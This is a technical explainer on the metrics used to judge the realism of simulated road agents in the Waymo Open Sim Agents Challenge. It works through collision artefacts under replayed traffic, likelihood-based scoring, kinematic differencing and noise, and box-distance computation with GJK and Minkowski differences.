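# Measuring the Realism of Simulated Road Agents: Kinematic, Interaction and Map Metrics

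## What does it mean for simulated traffic to be realistic?

Traffic simulation is one of the main ways developers of self-driving vehicles check their software before it reaches public roads. The software steers one vehicle, the tested vehicle, through a computer model of a street, and the developers count what goes wrong. A simulated mile costs less than a real one and puts nobody at risk, and developers can run the same difficult situation thousands of times. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) lists the statistical validation of safety, with many randomised trials, among the most promising uses of simulation. The paper, from the American robotaxi company Waymo, set up the public benchmark that standardised the measurements in this field.

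A simulator's crash count means little unless the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. A simulated agent, or sim agent, is a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian whose movement a model generates. Waymo's benchmark represents these agents as moving boxes, much like the output of a self-driving vehicle's perception software, and does not simulate camera images or laser scans.

### Traffic that never yields and traffic that always does

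The simplest source of simulated traffic is a recorded drive, or log, which contains the tracks of all road users as a real vehicle's sensors and tracking software recorded them. Developers load the scene, put the new software in control of the recording vehicle, and replay everyone else's tracks. The replayed movements are real because they were recorded on the road. Problems arise when the new software drives differently from the original vehicle. Montali and colleagues call this gap pose divergence, and it can be a difference in position, heading, speed or acceleration.

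Suppose the recorded vehicle crossed a junction at a steady 10 metres per second with another car 8 metres behind it. The new software brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, for a pedestrian near the kerb. The tested vehicle is 4 metres behind the recorded vehicle's position after two seconds, and 9 metres behind after three. The car behind replays its recorded motion, so it keeps going and hits the tested vehicle just before the three-second mark.

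Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four driving systems against replayed traffic in *AETHER*, a simulator built from recorded drives, and 39 to 47% of the runs ended in a collision. In 195 of 656 runs, the collision was not the tested vehicle's fault. When the researchers let the surrounding vehicles brake, that number fell to 9, while collisions that were the tested vehicle's fault went from 113 to 139, a change within statistical noise. Nearly all of the collisions that were not the tested vehicle's fault were rear-end collisions, partly because the fault rule excuses a vehicle that a faster one hits from behind. Li and colleagues did not check whether their braking traffic matches real driving.

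Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *ReactSim-Bench*. They gave the tested vehicle a new, drivable path in 2,636 scenes, and replayed traffic collided with the vehicle in 83.46% of them. They chose the paths to cause conflict, so the figure describes hard cases rather than a typical rate.

Replay still has defenders. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark for driving systems, chooses to replay its traffic because the trajectories are real and the runs are efficient and reproducible, though it lists the lack of reaction as a drawback. *DriveMLP* (2026) argues for replay in training because its reward compares the learning system with the recorded human driver, and that comparison makes sense only if the other road users do what they did around that human. These are decent reasons to train on replay, or to compare two systems under fixed conditions, but they do not make a crash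 with a car that could not brake any more informative.

The usual alternative to replaying recorded traffic is to control each vehicle with a rule. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula, sets a vehicle's acceleration from the gap to whatever is directly ahead and the difference in speed. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) built a version into Waymo's research simulator, *Waymax*, in which each vehicle follows its recorded path and the formula sets only its speed. They then trained driving systems by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a penalty for each collision or road departure) against either replayed or IDM traffic, and tested each system against both.

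| Traffic during training | Collision rate against replayed traffic | Collision rate against IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 8.67% | 4.91% |
| IDM | 25.15% | 6.50% |

The system in the bottom row looks acceptable among IDM vehicles but crashes nearly four times as often among replayed ones. Some of those crashes must be the unavoidable kind described above, but the system in the top row faced the same replayed traffic and crashed a third as often. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that IDM vehicles stop for the tested vehicle, so the learner has little reason to avoid collisions itself.

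Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Planners Meet Reality* that evaluating driving systems in passive IDM traffic can hide their weaknesses and bias their ranking, and that IDM vehicles cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes. In nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, IDM controls only the vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists remain recordings because, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains, their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

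Montali and colleagues note that replayed agents greatly overstate how aggressive real drivers are, while IDM agents are too accommodating. They wanted a benchmark that would reward behavior between the two.

### The Waymo task

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) opened in March 2023. It uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), which contains 486,995 training scenes, 44,097 validation scenes and 44,920 test scenes. Each scene is a nine-second recording with a map, cut with some overlap from one of 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each. Scenes have ten steps a second. Entrants receive the first 11 steps, about one second, as history, along with the map and the traffic signals. Their models then simulate the remaining 80 steps, or eight seconds.

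The model must move every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian that has a valid track at the last step of the history, up to 128 agents including the recording vehicle. Each agent is a box, and at every step the entrant reports its heading and the three-dimensional position of its centre. Waymo requires 32 complete simulated futures, called rollouts, for each scene. A full scene therefore has 128 agents × 80 steps × 32 rollouts = 327,680 box positions, each with a heading, which are compared with a single recorded future of at most 10,240 positions.

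The rollouts must also run in closed loop, with each agent receiving the updated scene at every step and responding to it. A model that generates all eight seconds at once from the history runs in open loop, and its cars cannot respond to anything that happens after the start. Waymo also requires that the part of the model that moves the tested vehicle and the part that moves everyone else each work only from the shared past, so that a developer could, in principle, replace the first part with a new release of real driving software.

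Enforcement is weak, as Montali and colleagues acknowledge. Entrants upload trajectories rather than software, so in 2023 the organisers relied on each team's written report to judge whether it had followed the rules. One of the best-placed entries that year, MTR+++, replanned only once every two seconds.

Zhang and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The entrant's model also drives the tested vehicle, so it never has to deal with a vehicle it does not control. They rebuilt several well-known models on nuPlan data and compared the two conditions. SMART, the model that won the 2024 challenge, averaged 0.0125 collisions with the tested vehicle per scene when it controlled every agent. When the tested vehicle followed an outside path, the average was 0.1419, about eleven times as high, even though this count included only collisions that were the simulated agent's fault. Some of the rise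 occurred because the outside paths were deliberately awkward. Montali and colleagues had noticed the problem themselves and suggested scoring entries against driving software that the entrant does not control.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more realistic agents do not necessarily react better. Their clearest example compares two older models, MTR and CTG. MTR strays further from the recorded tracks and has less lifelike speeds and accelerations, but it causes only 0.15 collisions per scene, compared with 0.62 for CTG. However, this comparison judges realism only by displacement and movement, not by the full WOSAC score, so it is weaker evidence about the benchmark than it seems.

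### One start, one recorded future

Montali and colleagues adopt a statistical definition of realism, in which realistic agents match the actual distribution of scenarios in real-world driving. Any starting situation could unfold in many ways, some likely and some rare, and a realistic simulator produces each of them about as often as it happens on real roads. Simulated traffic should therefore include rude and distracted drivers, as well as near misses. An agent that always drives impeccably is unrealistic by this standard. Montali and colleagues are also wary of entries that filter out every collision, because this trims the tail of the distribution, where a bad driving system ought to get into trouble.

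Nobody can observe this distribution, because a given moment on a given street happens only once. A simulator can produce any number of futures from the same start, but the log contains only one real future to compare them with.

WOSAC's way round this is to reverse the comparison. It does not matter whether any particular rollout resembles the recording. The evaluator estimates how probable the recorded future was according to the simulator, and averages over many scenes. In its ideal form the quantity to minimise is the average negative log-likelihood,

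$$\text{NLL}^* = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(\text{future}_i \mid \text{past}_i),$$

where *N* is the number of scenes and *q* is the probability that the simulator assigns to what really happened.

A small example shows why this works with only one recorded future per scene. Suppose that at a certain kind of junction 70% of drivers turn left and 30% go straight. A simulator that gives these outcomes their true probabilities gets an average negative log-likelihood of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61. One that splits them evenly gets 0.69, and one that sends 90% to the left gets 0.76. If a simulator always simulates a left turn, its average becomes infinite as soon as one driver goes straight, because it gave that outcome probability zero. The average over many scenes is lowest for the simulator with the true 70:30 split, even though no single scene shows that split.

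Two problems make this formula hard to use as a score. A whole future for 128 agents has too many dimensions to estimate its probability directly, so WOSAC reduces it to a few measurements such as speed and distance. Many models can also generate futures but can't compute their probabilities, so the evaluator estimates them from histograms of the 32 rollouts.

A third obstacle has no such fix. In their survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out that recorded drives are passive observations, while the purpose of simulation is to find out what the surrounding traffic would have done had the tested vehicle behaved differently. The log does not show this. A high likelihood for the recorded future is good evidence about ordinary driving but only indirect evidence about how traffic would react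 to a manoeuvre the vehicle never made.

### Why not just count crashes, or measure the distance from the log?

A low collision rate does not show that simulated traffic resembles real traffic. If every agent in a simulator stays parked, the collision rate is zero, or close to it if something was already moving towards a parked car. Montali and colleagues make this point about static agents in general.

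Measuring the distance from the log is more tempting. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between where an agent is in the simulation and where it was in the recording at the same moment:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert,$$

with $\hat{y}_t$ the simulated position, $y_t$ the recorded one and *T* the number of steps. It treats the recorded future as the only correct one.

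At a fork where half of all drivers go left and half go right, ADE cannot distinguish between an agent that always goes left, one that chooses at random, as real drivers in effect do, and one that drives straight on between the branches into the barrier. When the branches are 20 metres apart, the agent that always goes left is exactly right half the time and 20 metres off the other half, so its average error is 10 metres. The random agent also averages 10 metres. So does the agent that drives into the barrier, because it is always 10 metres from the recorded car.

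A common fix is minADE, which scores only the rollout closest to the recorded trajectory. This avoids penalizing variety, but a simulator with one good rollout and 31 that end in pile-ups scores as well as one with 32 good ones.

In the 2023 results, ranking entries by ADE or minADE gave a different order from WOSAC's combined score. The winner, MVTE, had an ADE of 3.86 metres, while the lower-ranked MTR+++ had 2.13 metres. Entries with a lower minADE tended to score higher, but those with a lower ADE did not. This disagreement alone would not prove ADE wrong, but the fork example does. The same bias appears in tests of driving software. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) reports that nuPlan rules tied to the human log penalize systems that do not imitate it, however well they drive.

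ADE is still used as a secondary metric. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports it alongside the WOSAC score and, in closed loop, treats it as a measure of similarity to what a human did, not of accuracy. That seems fair, as long as nobody takes a lower ADE to mean better driving.

### What the benchmark measures and what it leaves out

WOSAC groups its measurements into three families. Kinematic measurements describe an agent's own motion through its speed, its turning rate and how quickly each changes. Interaction measurements describe its relation to other road users through its distance to the nearest one, collisions and time to collision. Map measurements describe its relation to the road through its distance to the road edge, road departures and, since the 2025 version, red-light running.

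Some things fall outside all three. Entrants are given the traffic lights and do not simulate them. Each box keeps its size from the last step of the history, although sizes in the recordings change from step to step as the tracking software revises its estimates. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the official evaluator also scores only a selected subset of the agents, so odd behaviour among the others can go uncounted.

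The largest omission is road users who arrive during the eight-second simulation. Entrants simulate only those present at the start, so a cyclist who came out from behind a parked van in the third second of the recorded drive is absent from the rollouts. Montali and colleagues recognised that driving software must be cautious near places where someone may emerge, and they planned to add measurements for agents that appear and disappear. The rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, which covers the 2025 version, still exclude such agents.

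## How are speed, acceleration and turning measured?

Entrants to the Waymo challenge upload the position and heading of each simulated agent's box for every tenth of a second. Montali and colleagues imposed no motion model, partly because the benchmark mixes cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so a simulated car can slide sideways, spin on the spot or jump three metres in a tenth of a second. To discourage this, Waymo compares the agents' linear speed, linear acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration with the recordings. Each of these four kinematic measurements has a weight of 0.05 in the 2025 score, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), so together they make up a fifth of it.

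### The four formulas

The evaluator receives no speeds, only positions and headings, so it has to obtain everything else by subtraction. Let $\mathbf{x}_t = (x_t, y_t, z_t)$ be the centre of the box at step $t$, $\theta_t$ its heading, and $\Delta t$ = 0.1 seconds. Then

$$v_t=\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{t+1}-\mathbf{x}_t\rVert}{\Delta t},\qquad a_t=\frac{v_{t+1}-v_t}{\Delta t},$$

$$\omega_t=\frac{\operatorname{wrap}(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)}{\Delta t},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\omega_{t+1}-\omega_t}{\Delta t},$$

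where $v$ is linear speed, $a$ linear acceleration, $\omega$ angular speed and $\alpha$ angular acceleration. The function "wrap" brings a difference between two headings into the range from −180° to 180°.

Suppose a car travels 1.00 metre in one 0.1-second step and 0.95 metres in the next. Its speeds are 10 and 9.5 m/s, so its acceleration is −5 m/s², which is hard braking. Over the same two steps, its heading goes from 358° to 359.5° and then to 1.5°. The changes are 1.5° and 2°, giving angular speeds of 15 and 20°/s and an angular acceleration of 50°/s².

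The speed calculation includes changes in height, which make little difference on ordinary roads. A car climbing a 10% slope at 10 m/s horizontally has a three-dimensional speed of 10.05 m/s. Cornelisse (2026), who works on the open-source driving simulator PufferDrive, lists the omission of height as one of two remaining differences between PufferDrive's version of the score and Waymo's.

Speed is never negative. Linear acceleration is positive when the agent speeds up and negative when it brakes, although Montali and colleagues call it "linear acceleration magnitude". In Waymo's definition, both angular measurements are also signed, which distinguishes left turns from right turns.

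### Why speed and not velocity?

Velocity has a direction, which must be measured relative to something. Montali and colleagues considered using the agent's own heading or a fixed global frame. They saw that in a global frame, the directions of travel would depend on how each city's streets are oriented, so two cities with identical driving could have different velocity distributions. Using speed avoids this problem.

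Because speed has no sign, it doesn't distinguish reversing from driving forward. A car backing out of a driveway at 2 m/s has the same speed as one pulling forward into it at 2 m/s. Acceleration calculated from speed is also distorted. If a car rolling forward at 1 m/s slows steadily to a stop and continues into reverse until it reaches 1 m/s backwards, all in two seconds, its velocity changes at a constant −1 m/s². But its speed falls for a second and then rises for a second, so the evaluator records −1 m/s² followed by +1 m/s², as if the driver had stopped and set off forward again.

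Montali and colleagues accept that the four measurements don't distinguish reversing from driving forwards, because reversing is rare and the simpler definition is easier to use. This is reasonable for recorded traffic but less so for simulated traffic, where a faulty model could send a car backwards along a whole street. Measuring velocity along the agent's own heading would have detected this without depending on compass direction.

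### Headings that wrap around

Headings of 359° and 1° are two degrees apart, but subtracting the first from the second gives −358°. Over a tenth of a second, that would be nearly ten full turns per second. A correct formula therefore wraps the difference to between −180° and 180°.

Montali and colleagues do this with a distance between angles,

$$d(\theta_{t+1},\theta_t)=\min\{|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t|,\;2\pi-|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t|\},$$

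and divide it by $\Delta t$. They call the result a signed derivative, but it cannot be negative. A left turn and a right turn at 20 degrees per second come out the same. They also apply $d$ to successive angular speeds, so on the printed formula angular acceleration loses its sign as well.

Whether the values are signed would affect scores. Suppose the recorded car turned left at a junction and in all 32 rollouts it turned right just as sharply. The rollouts would match the recorded turn perfectly if the values were unsigned, but none would match it if they were signed.

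The printed formula is probably a mistake. Waymo's 2023, 2024 and 2025 challenge pages all describe angular speed as a signed change in yaw (heading), as does the 2025 paper on reinforcement fine-tuning. Waymo's evaluation code produces the leaderboard, so it is the right reference for the sign when recomputing the score.

### How subtraction magnifies noise

Perception software estimates each recorded position, and a small error in position becomes a large error in acceleration. Suppose a car drives straight ahead, and each recorded position along its path has an independent random error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 centimetres.

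Speed is calculated from the difference between two positions. The variances of the two position errors add, so the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.071 metres. Dividing by 0.1 seconds gives a speed error of about 0.71 m/s, which is tolerable at town speeds.

Acceleration depends on three positions:

$$a_t=\frac{x_{t+2}-2x_{t+1}+x_t}{\Delta t^2}.$$

The middle position counts twice because it ends one step and begins the next, so an error that makes the first step too long also makes the second too short. The variance of the sum is therefore (1 + 4 + 1)σ², and the acceleration error is √6 × 0.05 / 0.01 ≈ 12.2 m/s², compared with about 8 m/s² for an emergency stop on a dry road. With this noise, a car cruising at constant speed would seem to alternate between braking and accelerating harder than any ordinary car can.

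The same happens with headings. An independent error of one degree in the heading at each step gives an error of about 14 degrees per second in angular speed, while a car that takes 4.5 seconds to make an ordinary right-angled turn averages only 20 degrees per second.

Position errors also make parked vehicles appear to move, and because speed is never negative, these errors don't average out to zero. If the 5-centimetre errors apply both lengthways and sideways, a parked car has an average measured speed of about 0.9 m/s, close to walking pace. Sideways errors hardly affect the measured speed of a moving car, because they are nearly at right angles to the much longer distance it travels between measurements.

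### Tracks smoothed after the drive

The tracks in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset are much better than this. They come from an offboard system, which processes the recording after the drive and can use later frames as well as earlier ones, whereas software on the road has only what the sensors have seen so far. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), who introduced the dataset in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, say the tracks are good enough for researchers to concentrate on behaviour and set perception noise aside.

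Offline processing makes errors smaller and makes neighbouring errors similar. The similarity matters more for acceleration. If the software places a car 5 centimetres too far forward at every step, the error cancels when positions are subtracted, so speed and acceleration are exact. If the error drifts smoothly between 5 centimetres too far forward and 5 too far back, repeating every two seconds, the speed is wrong by at most 0.16 m/s and the acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s². These acceleration errors are around twenty times smaller than before, although the position errors are about the same size.

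So the figure of 12 m/s² shows the risk of using raw tracks, not the error in Waymo's data. There is evidence that the smoothing also removed some real motion.

Any noise left in the recording affects the score, because the evaluator looks up each recorded value in the distribution of values from the rollouts. If the recorded accelerations jitter and the simulated cars move smoothly, many recorded values are rare in the rollouts, and the smooth agent scores lower. An entrant could therefore gain by adding jitter. In the 2023 results, adding random noise to a constant-velocity baseline roughly doubled its speed and acceleration scores, though much of that gain may have come from the variety this introduced.

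### The 2024 change

In March 2024 Waymo announced that it had made the kinematic measurements more precise "by taking smoother estimates of speed and acceleration features". The announcement contains no formula. The textbook way to get a smoother estimate is the central difference, which uses the step before and the step after:

$$v_t=\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{t+1}-\mathbf{x}_{t-1}\rVert}{2\Delta t},\qquad a_t=\frac{v_{t+1}-v_{t-1}}{2\Delta t}.$$

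The position errors are the same size as before, but the evaluator now divides them by a longer time. The table shows both methods applied to the straight-line example.

| Error in position | Method | Error in speed | Error in acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 5 cm | Successive steps | 0.71 m/s | 12.2 m/s² |
| Independent, 5 cm | Central difference | 0.35 m/s | 3.1 m/s² |
| Smooth drift of up to 5 cm, two-second cycle | Successive steps | at most 0.16 m/s | at most 0.5 m/s² |
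| Constant, 5 cm | Either | 0 | 0 |

Central differencing halves the error in speed and cuts the error in acceleration to a quarter. But it lowers the largest errors from the slow drift by less than 3%, because averaging over a few tenths of a second hardly reduces an error that takes two seconds to complete a cycle.

Any such method also blurs real motion. A central-difference acceleration averages three successive one-step accelerations, weighted a quarter, a half and a quarter. Braking at 6 m/s² for a tenth of a second therefore shows up as 1.5, 3 and 1.5 m/s² in three successive measurements. Real drivers mostly brake for longer than that, so the effect on recorded traffic is small.

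In simulated traffic, central differences can hide faults that a kinematic check should find. Suppose a faulty agent averages 10 m/s by alternating between steps of 1.2 and 0.8 metres. Successive differences give speeds of 12 and 8 m/s and implausible accelerations of plus and minus 40 m/s². Central differences give a constant speed of 10 m/s and zero acceleration, because every two-step distance is 2 metres. This smoothing is still defensible, because noise in the recordings can look much like this fault, and an evaluator who can't tell the two apart learns little from either.

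The same issue affects entries that do not run their models at every step. The 2024 rules allowed a model to run as rarely as once a second, with interpolation in between. If an agent goes from 10 to 12 m/s and the entrant joins its positions with straight lines, the whole change happens in a single step, at 20 m/s², rather than over a second at 2 m/s². Central differencing gives accelerations of 5, 10 and 5 m/s² instead, which are still too high but less noticeable.

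Waymo recalibrated the histogram bins in the same update and left the old leaderboards unchanged. Kinematic scores from 2023 and 2024 are therefore not comparable, and a change between the two years can't be attributed to smoothing alone.

### Motions that no vehicle could make

Although Cornelisse criticises the benchmark in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, he says the kinematic measurements give a meaningful signal of realism and physical feasibility. This is true for gross errors such as a three-metre leap, which is measured as a speed of 30 m/s. But none of the four measurements tests whether motion is physically possible, and impossible motion can pass all of them.

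None of these measurements detects sideways slip, because none compares the direction a car faces with the direction it moves. A car that faces north and slides east at a steady 5 m/s has a speed of 5 m/s and zero acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration. A car driving normally along a straight road at the same speed has identical values.

Turns that are too tight go undetected because the evaluator measures speed and angular speed separately. The radius of a turn is the speed divided by the angular speed in radians. Many cars move at 1 m/s and many turn at 30 degrees per second, but a car doing both at once would have a turning radius of 1.9 metres, much tighter than its steering allows. At higher speeds, grip limits how tightly a car can turn. A car cornering at 15 m/s and 40 degrees per second has a sideways acceleration of 10.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can hold on a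 dry road. If its speed is constant, its linear acceleration is still zero, because that metric covers only changes in speed.

A motion model prevents these faults at the source. The modeller's software chooses controls, such as acceleration and steering, and the motion model converts them into positions. In a unicycle model the agent always moves the way it faces, which rules out slip but still allows a turn on the spot. A bicycle model treats a car as one front and one rear wheel joined by a rigid frame. Its angular speed is

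$$\omega=\frac{v\tan\delta}{L},$$

with $\delta$ the steering angle and $L$ the distance between the wheels. A stationary car cannot turn, and the steering limit sets the tightest circle. Montali and colleagues list two simulation methods that use a unicycle model, BITS and TrafficBots, and one simulator that uses a bicycle model, Nocturne, and say that most others have no such constraint. Waymax, Waymo's research simulator, has a bicycle model and also an option to set positions directly.

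How much a motion model rules out depends on its limits. The research group Emerge Lab documents two models for its driving simulator. The first is a standard bicycle model with steering values between −1 and 1. If those are radians, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles could turn in a circle of radius 1.8 metres, about the same as the impossible turn above. The second model limits steering to 0.55 radians, which gives a more believable radius of 4.6 metres. It also keeps speed between 0 and 20 m/s, so its cars cannot reverse or drive at motorway speeds.

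A bicycle model does not describe a pedestrian, so a benchmark that imposed motion models would need a different one for each type of agent. That makes it reasonable to leave entrants free, but Waymo could still have measured slip and turning radius for vehicles, since the uploaded positions and headings are enough to compute both. One 2023 entry, MTR+++, dealt with inaccurate headings by computing them from its own positions, which makes slip impossible. This method is sensitive to small position errors at low speed. If a car moves forward 10 centimetres in a step, a sideways error of 5 centimetres changes its heading by 27 degrees.

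### Jerk, and driving that suits the situation

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch. Suppose two cars each lose 4 m/s over four seconds. One brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds and then coasts. The other switches between braking at 2 m/s² and coasting at every time step, with a jerk of 20 m/s³ each time. When acceleration is calculated from successive steps, both cars have the same distribution, half −2 m/s² and half zero, although they spend different amounts of time at each speed. With central differences, the second car seems to brake at a constant 1 m/s², so it appears to be driven more gently than the first.

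Emerge Lab's second model controls jerk directly. Its longitudinal options are −15, −4, 0 and 4 m/s³, so a coasting car needs at least four steps to brake at 6 m/s².

Others measure jerk afterwards. According to Montali and colleagues, BITS compares the distributions of speed and jerk in simulated traffic with those in recorded traffic across a whole dataset, and Symphony does the same for path curvature. In their own experiments, they found that such dataset-wide comparisons had limited sensitivity, which is one reason to score each scene separately. Noise also limits jerk measurements. Independent 5-centimetre position errors produce a jerk error of about 224 m/s³, fifteen times the hardest braking jerk in Emerge Lab's model, so measuring jerk makes sense only on well-smoothed tracks.

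None of these additions would show whether a manoeuvre suited the situation. Braking at 3 m/s² is sensible when a child steps off the kerb but strange on an empty road, and the measured deceleration is the same in both cases. Cornelisse points out that the evaluator also ignores timing, because it pools each agent's speeds and accelerations over the whole eight seconds. A simulated driver who brakes hard in the first second can score the same as one who brakes just as hard in the seventh, when the light ahead turns red. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* adds rates of abnormal events, counted over every moving agent in the scene, to detect behaviour of this sort that the likelihood scores miss.

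## How is the distance between two vehicles computed, and when is it a collision?

Kinematic measurements describe each agent on its own, while interaction measurements describe it in relation to other road users. Two of the interaction measurements, the distance to the nearest road user and the collision flag, come from the signed distance between two boxes, which is positive when there is a gap between them and negative when they overlap. In the 2023 score, Montali and colleagues gave collisions twice the weight of most other measurements to promote safety, so errors in this geometry affect the score more than errors in, say, angular speed.

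### Why the distance between centres is not enough

The distance between two cars' centres can't reliably show whether they have collided, although it would be the quickest check because entrants upload the centre of each box. Unlike discs, cars touch at different centre distances depending on their positions and headings. If two cars are each 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, their centres are 4.5 metres apart when they touch nose to tail, 2 metres apart when they touch side by side, and 3.25 metres apart when one drives squarely into the other's side. A threshold of 4.5 metres would count every pair of cars driving abreast in lanes 3.5 metres apart as a crash, while a threshold of 2 metres would miss a rear-end collision until one car was 2.5 metres into the other.

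The distance between centres is even more misleading for longer vehicles. A car driving beside a bus 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, with their centres 4 metres apart, has a gap of 1.75 metres, but a car directly ahead of the bus, with their centres 8 metres apart, has already collided with it.

Whether two vehicles collide can depend on their headings alone. Suppose the second car's centre is 4.0 metres ahead of the first car's and 1.2 metres to the left, so the centres are 4.18 metres apart. If both cars face the same way, they overlap. If the second car is crossing at a right angle, only half its width extends from its centre towards the first car, which leaves a gap of 0.75 metres.

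### Turning two boxes into one shape

The standard solution replaces the two shapes with a single one, the Minkowski difference. For shapes $X$ and $Y$ it is the set

$$Z=\{\,y-x : x\in X,\; y\in Y\,\}.$$

Each point of $Z$ is a displacement from some point of the first car to some point of the second. The gap between the cars is the length of the shortest such displacement, which is the distance from the origin to the nearest point of $Z$:

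$$\operatorname{dist}(X,Y)=\min_{x\in X,\,y\in Y}\lVert y-x\rVert=\min_{z\in Z}\lVert z\rVert.$$

If the cars share a point, the displacement from that point to itself is zero, so $Z$ contains the origin. The reverse also holds, because a zero displacement means some point belongs to both cars.

For two parallel cars of 4.5 by 2 metres, $Z$ is a 9 by 4 metre rectangle centred on the offset between the cars' centres. Suppose the second car's centre is 5.5 metres ahead of the first's and 1.2 metres to the left. Then $Z$ runs from 1.0 to 10.0 metres lengthways and from −0.8 to 3.2 metres sideways. Its nearest point to the origin is (1.0, 0), so the gap is 1.0 metre, which matches the bumper-to-bumper distance.

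If the second car is only 4.0 metres ahead, still 1.2 metres to the left, the rectangle runs from −0.5 to 8.5 metres lengthways and from −0.8 to 3.2 metres sideways, and it contains the origin. The nearest side is 0.5 metres away, so the signed distance is −0.5 metres. The shortest move that would separate the cars is to shift the first car half a metre straight backwards. Separating them sideways would take 0.8 metres.

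If the second car is 5.5 metres ahead and 2.8 metres to the left, the nearest point of $Z$ to the origin is a corner, (1.0, 0.8), and the gap is √(1.0² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.28 metres. If the cars are at an angle to each other, $Z$ has more sides. According to the documentation of CGAL, an open-source geometry library, the boundary of the sum of two convex polygons is made up of copies of all their edges. A Minkowski difference is the same sum with one shape reflected through the origin, so for two boxes it has up to eight sides.

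### GJK step by step

The most direct way to build $Z$ is to subtract every corner of one shape from every corner of the other and find the outline of the resulting points, but this is slow when the shapes have many corners. The Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi algorithm (GJK), published in 1988, finds the distance without building $Z$. *Computing Distance* (Catto, 2010), a tutorial for game programmers, explains GJK for flat shapes using two ideas.

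The first is the support point, the corner of a shape that lies furthest in a given direction. The support point of $Z$ in direction $d$ is the support point of $Y$ in direction $d$ minus the support point of $X$ in the opposite direction. The algorithm can therefore get any corner of $Z$ directly from the two cars. The second idea is the simplex, which in two dimensions is a point, a line segment or a triangle. GJK keeps a simplex made of corners of $Z$ and moves it towards the origin:

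1. Start with any corner of $Z$.
2. Find the point of the simplex closest to the origin, and drop any corner that does not help to define it.
3. Find the support point of $Z$ in the direction from that closest point to the origin.
4. If this corner is already in the simplex, stop, because no part of $Z$ is closer. Otherwise add it and return to step 2.
5. If the simplex ever becomes a triangle that contains the origin, stop, because the shapes overlap.

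For the two cars with a 1.0-metre gap, starting from the worst possible corner, the algorithm needs three rounds.

| Round | Simplex | Closest point to the origin | Distance | Next support point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10.0, 3.2) | (10.0, 3.2) | 10.50 m | (1.0, −0.8) |
| 2 | (10.0, 3.2) and (1.0, −0.8) | (1.0, −0.8) | 1.28 m | (1.0, 3.2) |
| 3 | (1.0, −0.8) and (1.0, 3.2) | (1.0, 0) | 1.00 m | none that is new |

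In the second round the far corner contributes nothing to the closest point, so the algorithm drops it.

For the overlapping cars, the algorithm starts at (8.5, 3.2) and adds (−0.5, −0.8). The closest point on the segment between these corners is 0.53 metres from the origin. The algorithm then adds (−0.5, 3.2). The three corners form a triangle that contains the origin, so the algorithm stops and returns a distance of zero.

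The GJK algorithm alone would return the same distance, zero, for a scrape of 2 centimetres and for a car 2 metres inside another. It detects an overlap by finding a triangle that contains the origin and whose corners are corners of $Z$, the Minkowski difference of the two vehicles' outlines. The depth of the overlap is the distance from the origin to the boundary of $Z$, but the triangle usually fills only part of $Z$, so its sides may be far from that boundary. Physics engines that need the depth usually run a second procedure, such as the expanding polytope algorithm, which enlarges the triangle until the side nearest the origin lies on the boundary of $Z$.

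GJK also needs careful implementation. Catto warns that small rounding errors in the search direction can lead to the wrong support point, and that a careless stopping rule can cause an infinite loop. Three corners in a line form a triangle with no area, which breaks a program that divides by the area. Vehicles on a road are usually parallel, and parallel boxes are prone to this problem because some of the differences between their corners lie along the sides of $Z$.

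### Where the negative numbers come from

Montali and colleagues say they use the Minkowski difference of box polygons and a "simplified version" of GJK. Their distances are negative when boxes overlap, which plain GJK cannot produce, so their version must also measure the depth of the overlap. They do not explain how, but there is an obvious way to do it for boxes. The Minkowski difference $Z$ of two boxes has at most eight sides, so a program can build all of it with little computation and compare the origin with every side, without any search.

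The programming reference site cp-algorithms describes most of this method. It builds the combined polygon in a time proportional to the number of corners and measures the distance from the origin, returning zero if the origin is inside. One more step gives the depth. Let $n_k$ be the direction that points straight out of side $k$, and let $b_k$ be the number for which every point $z$ of the polygon satisfies $n_k\cdot z\le b_k$. The origin is inside when no $b_k$ is negative, and then

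$$\text{signed distance}=-\min_k b_k .$$

For the overlapping cars, the four values are 0.5, 0.8, 3.2 and 8.5 metres, so the signed distance is −0.5 metres. When the origin is outside, the signed distance is the ordinary distance to the nearest side or corner.

The distance calculation uses the same fixed sequence of operations for every pair of boxes, so it suits hardware that processes many pairs at once. A full scene of 128 agents has 8,128 pairs, which makes about 20.8 million distances over 80 steps and 32 rollouts.

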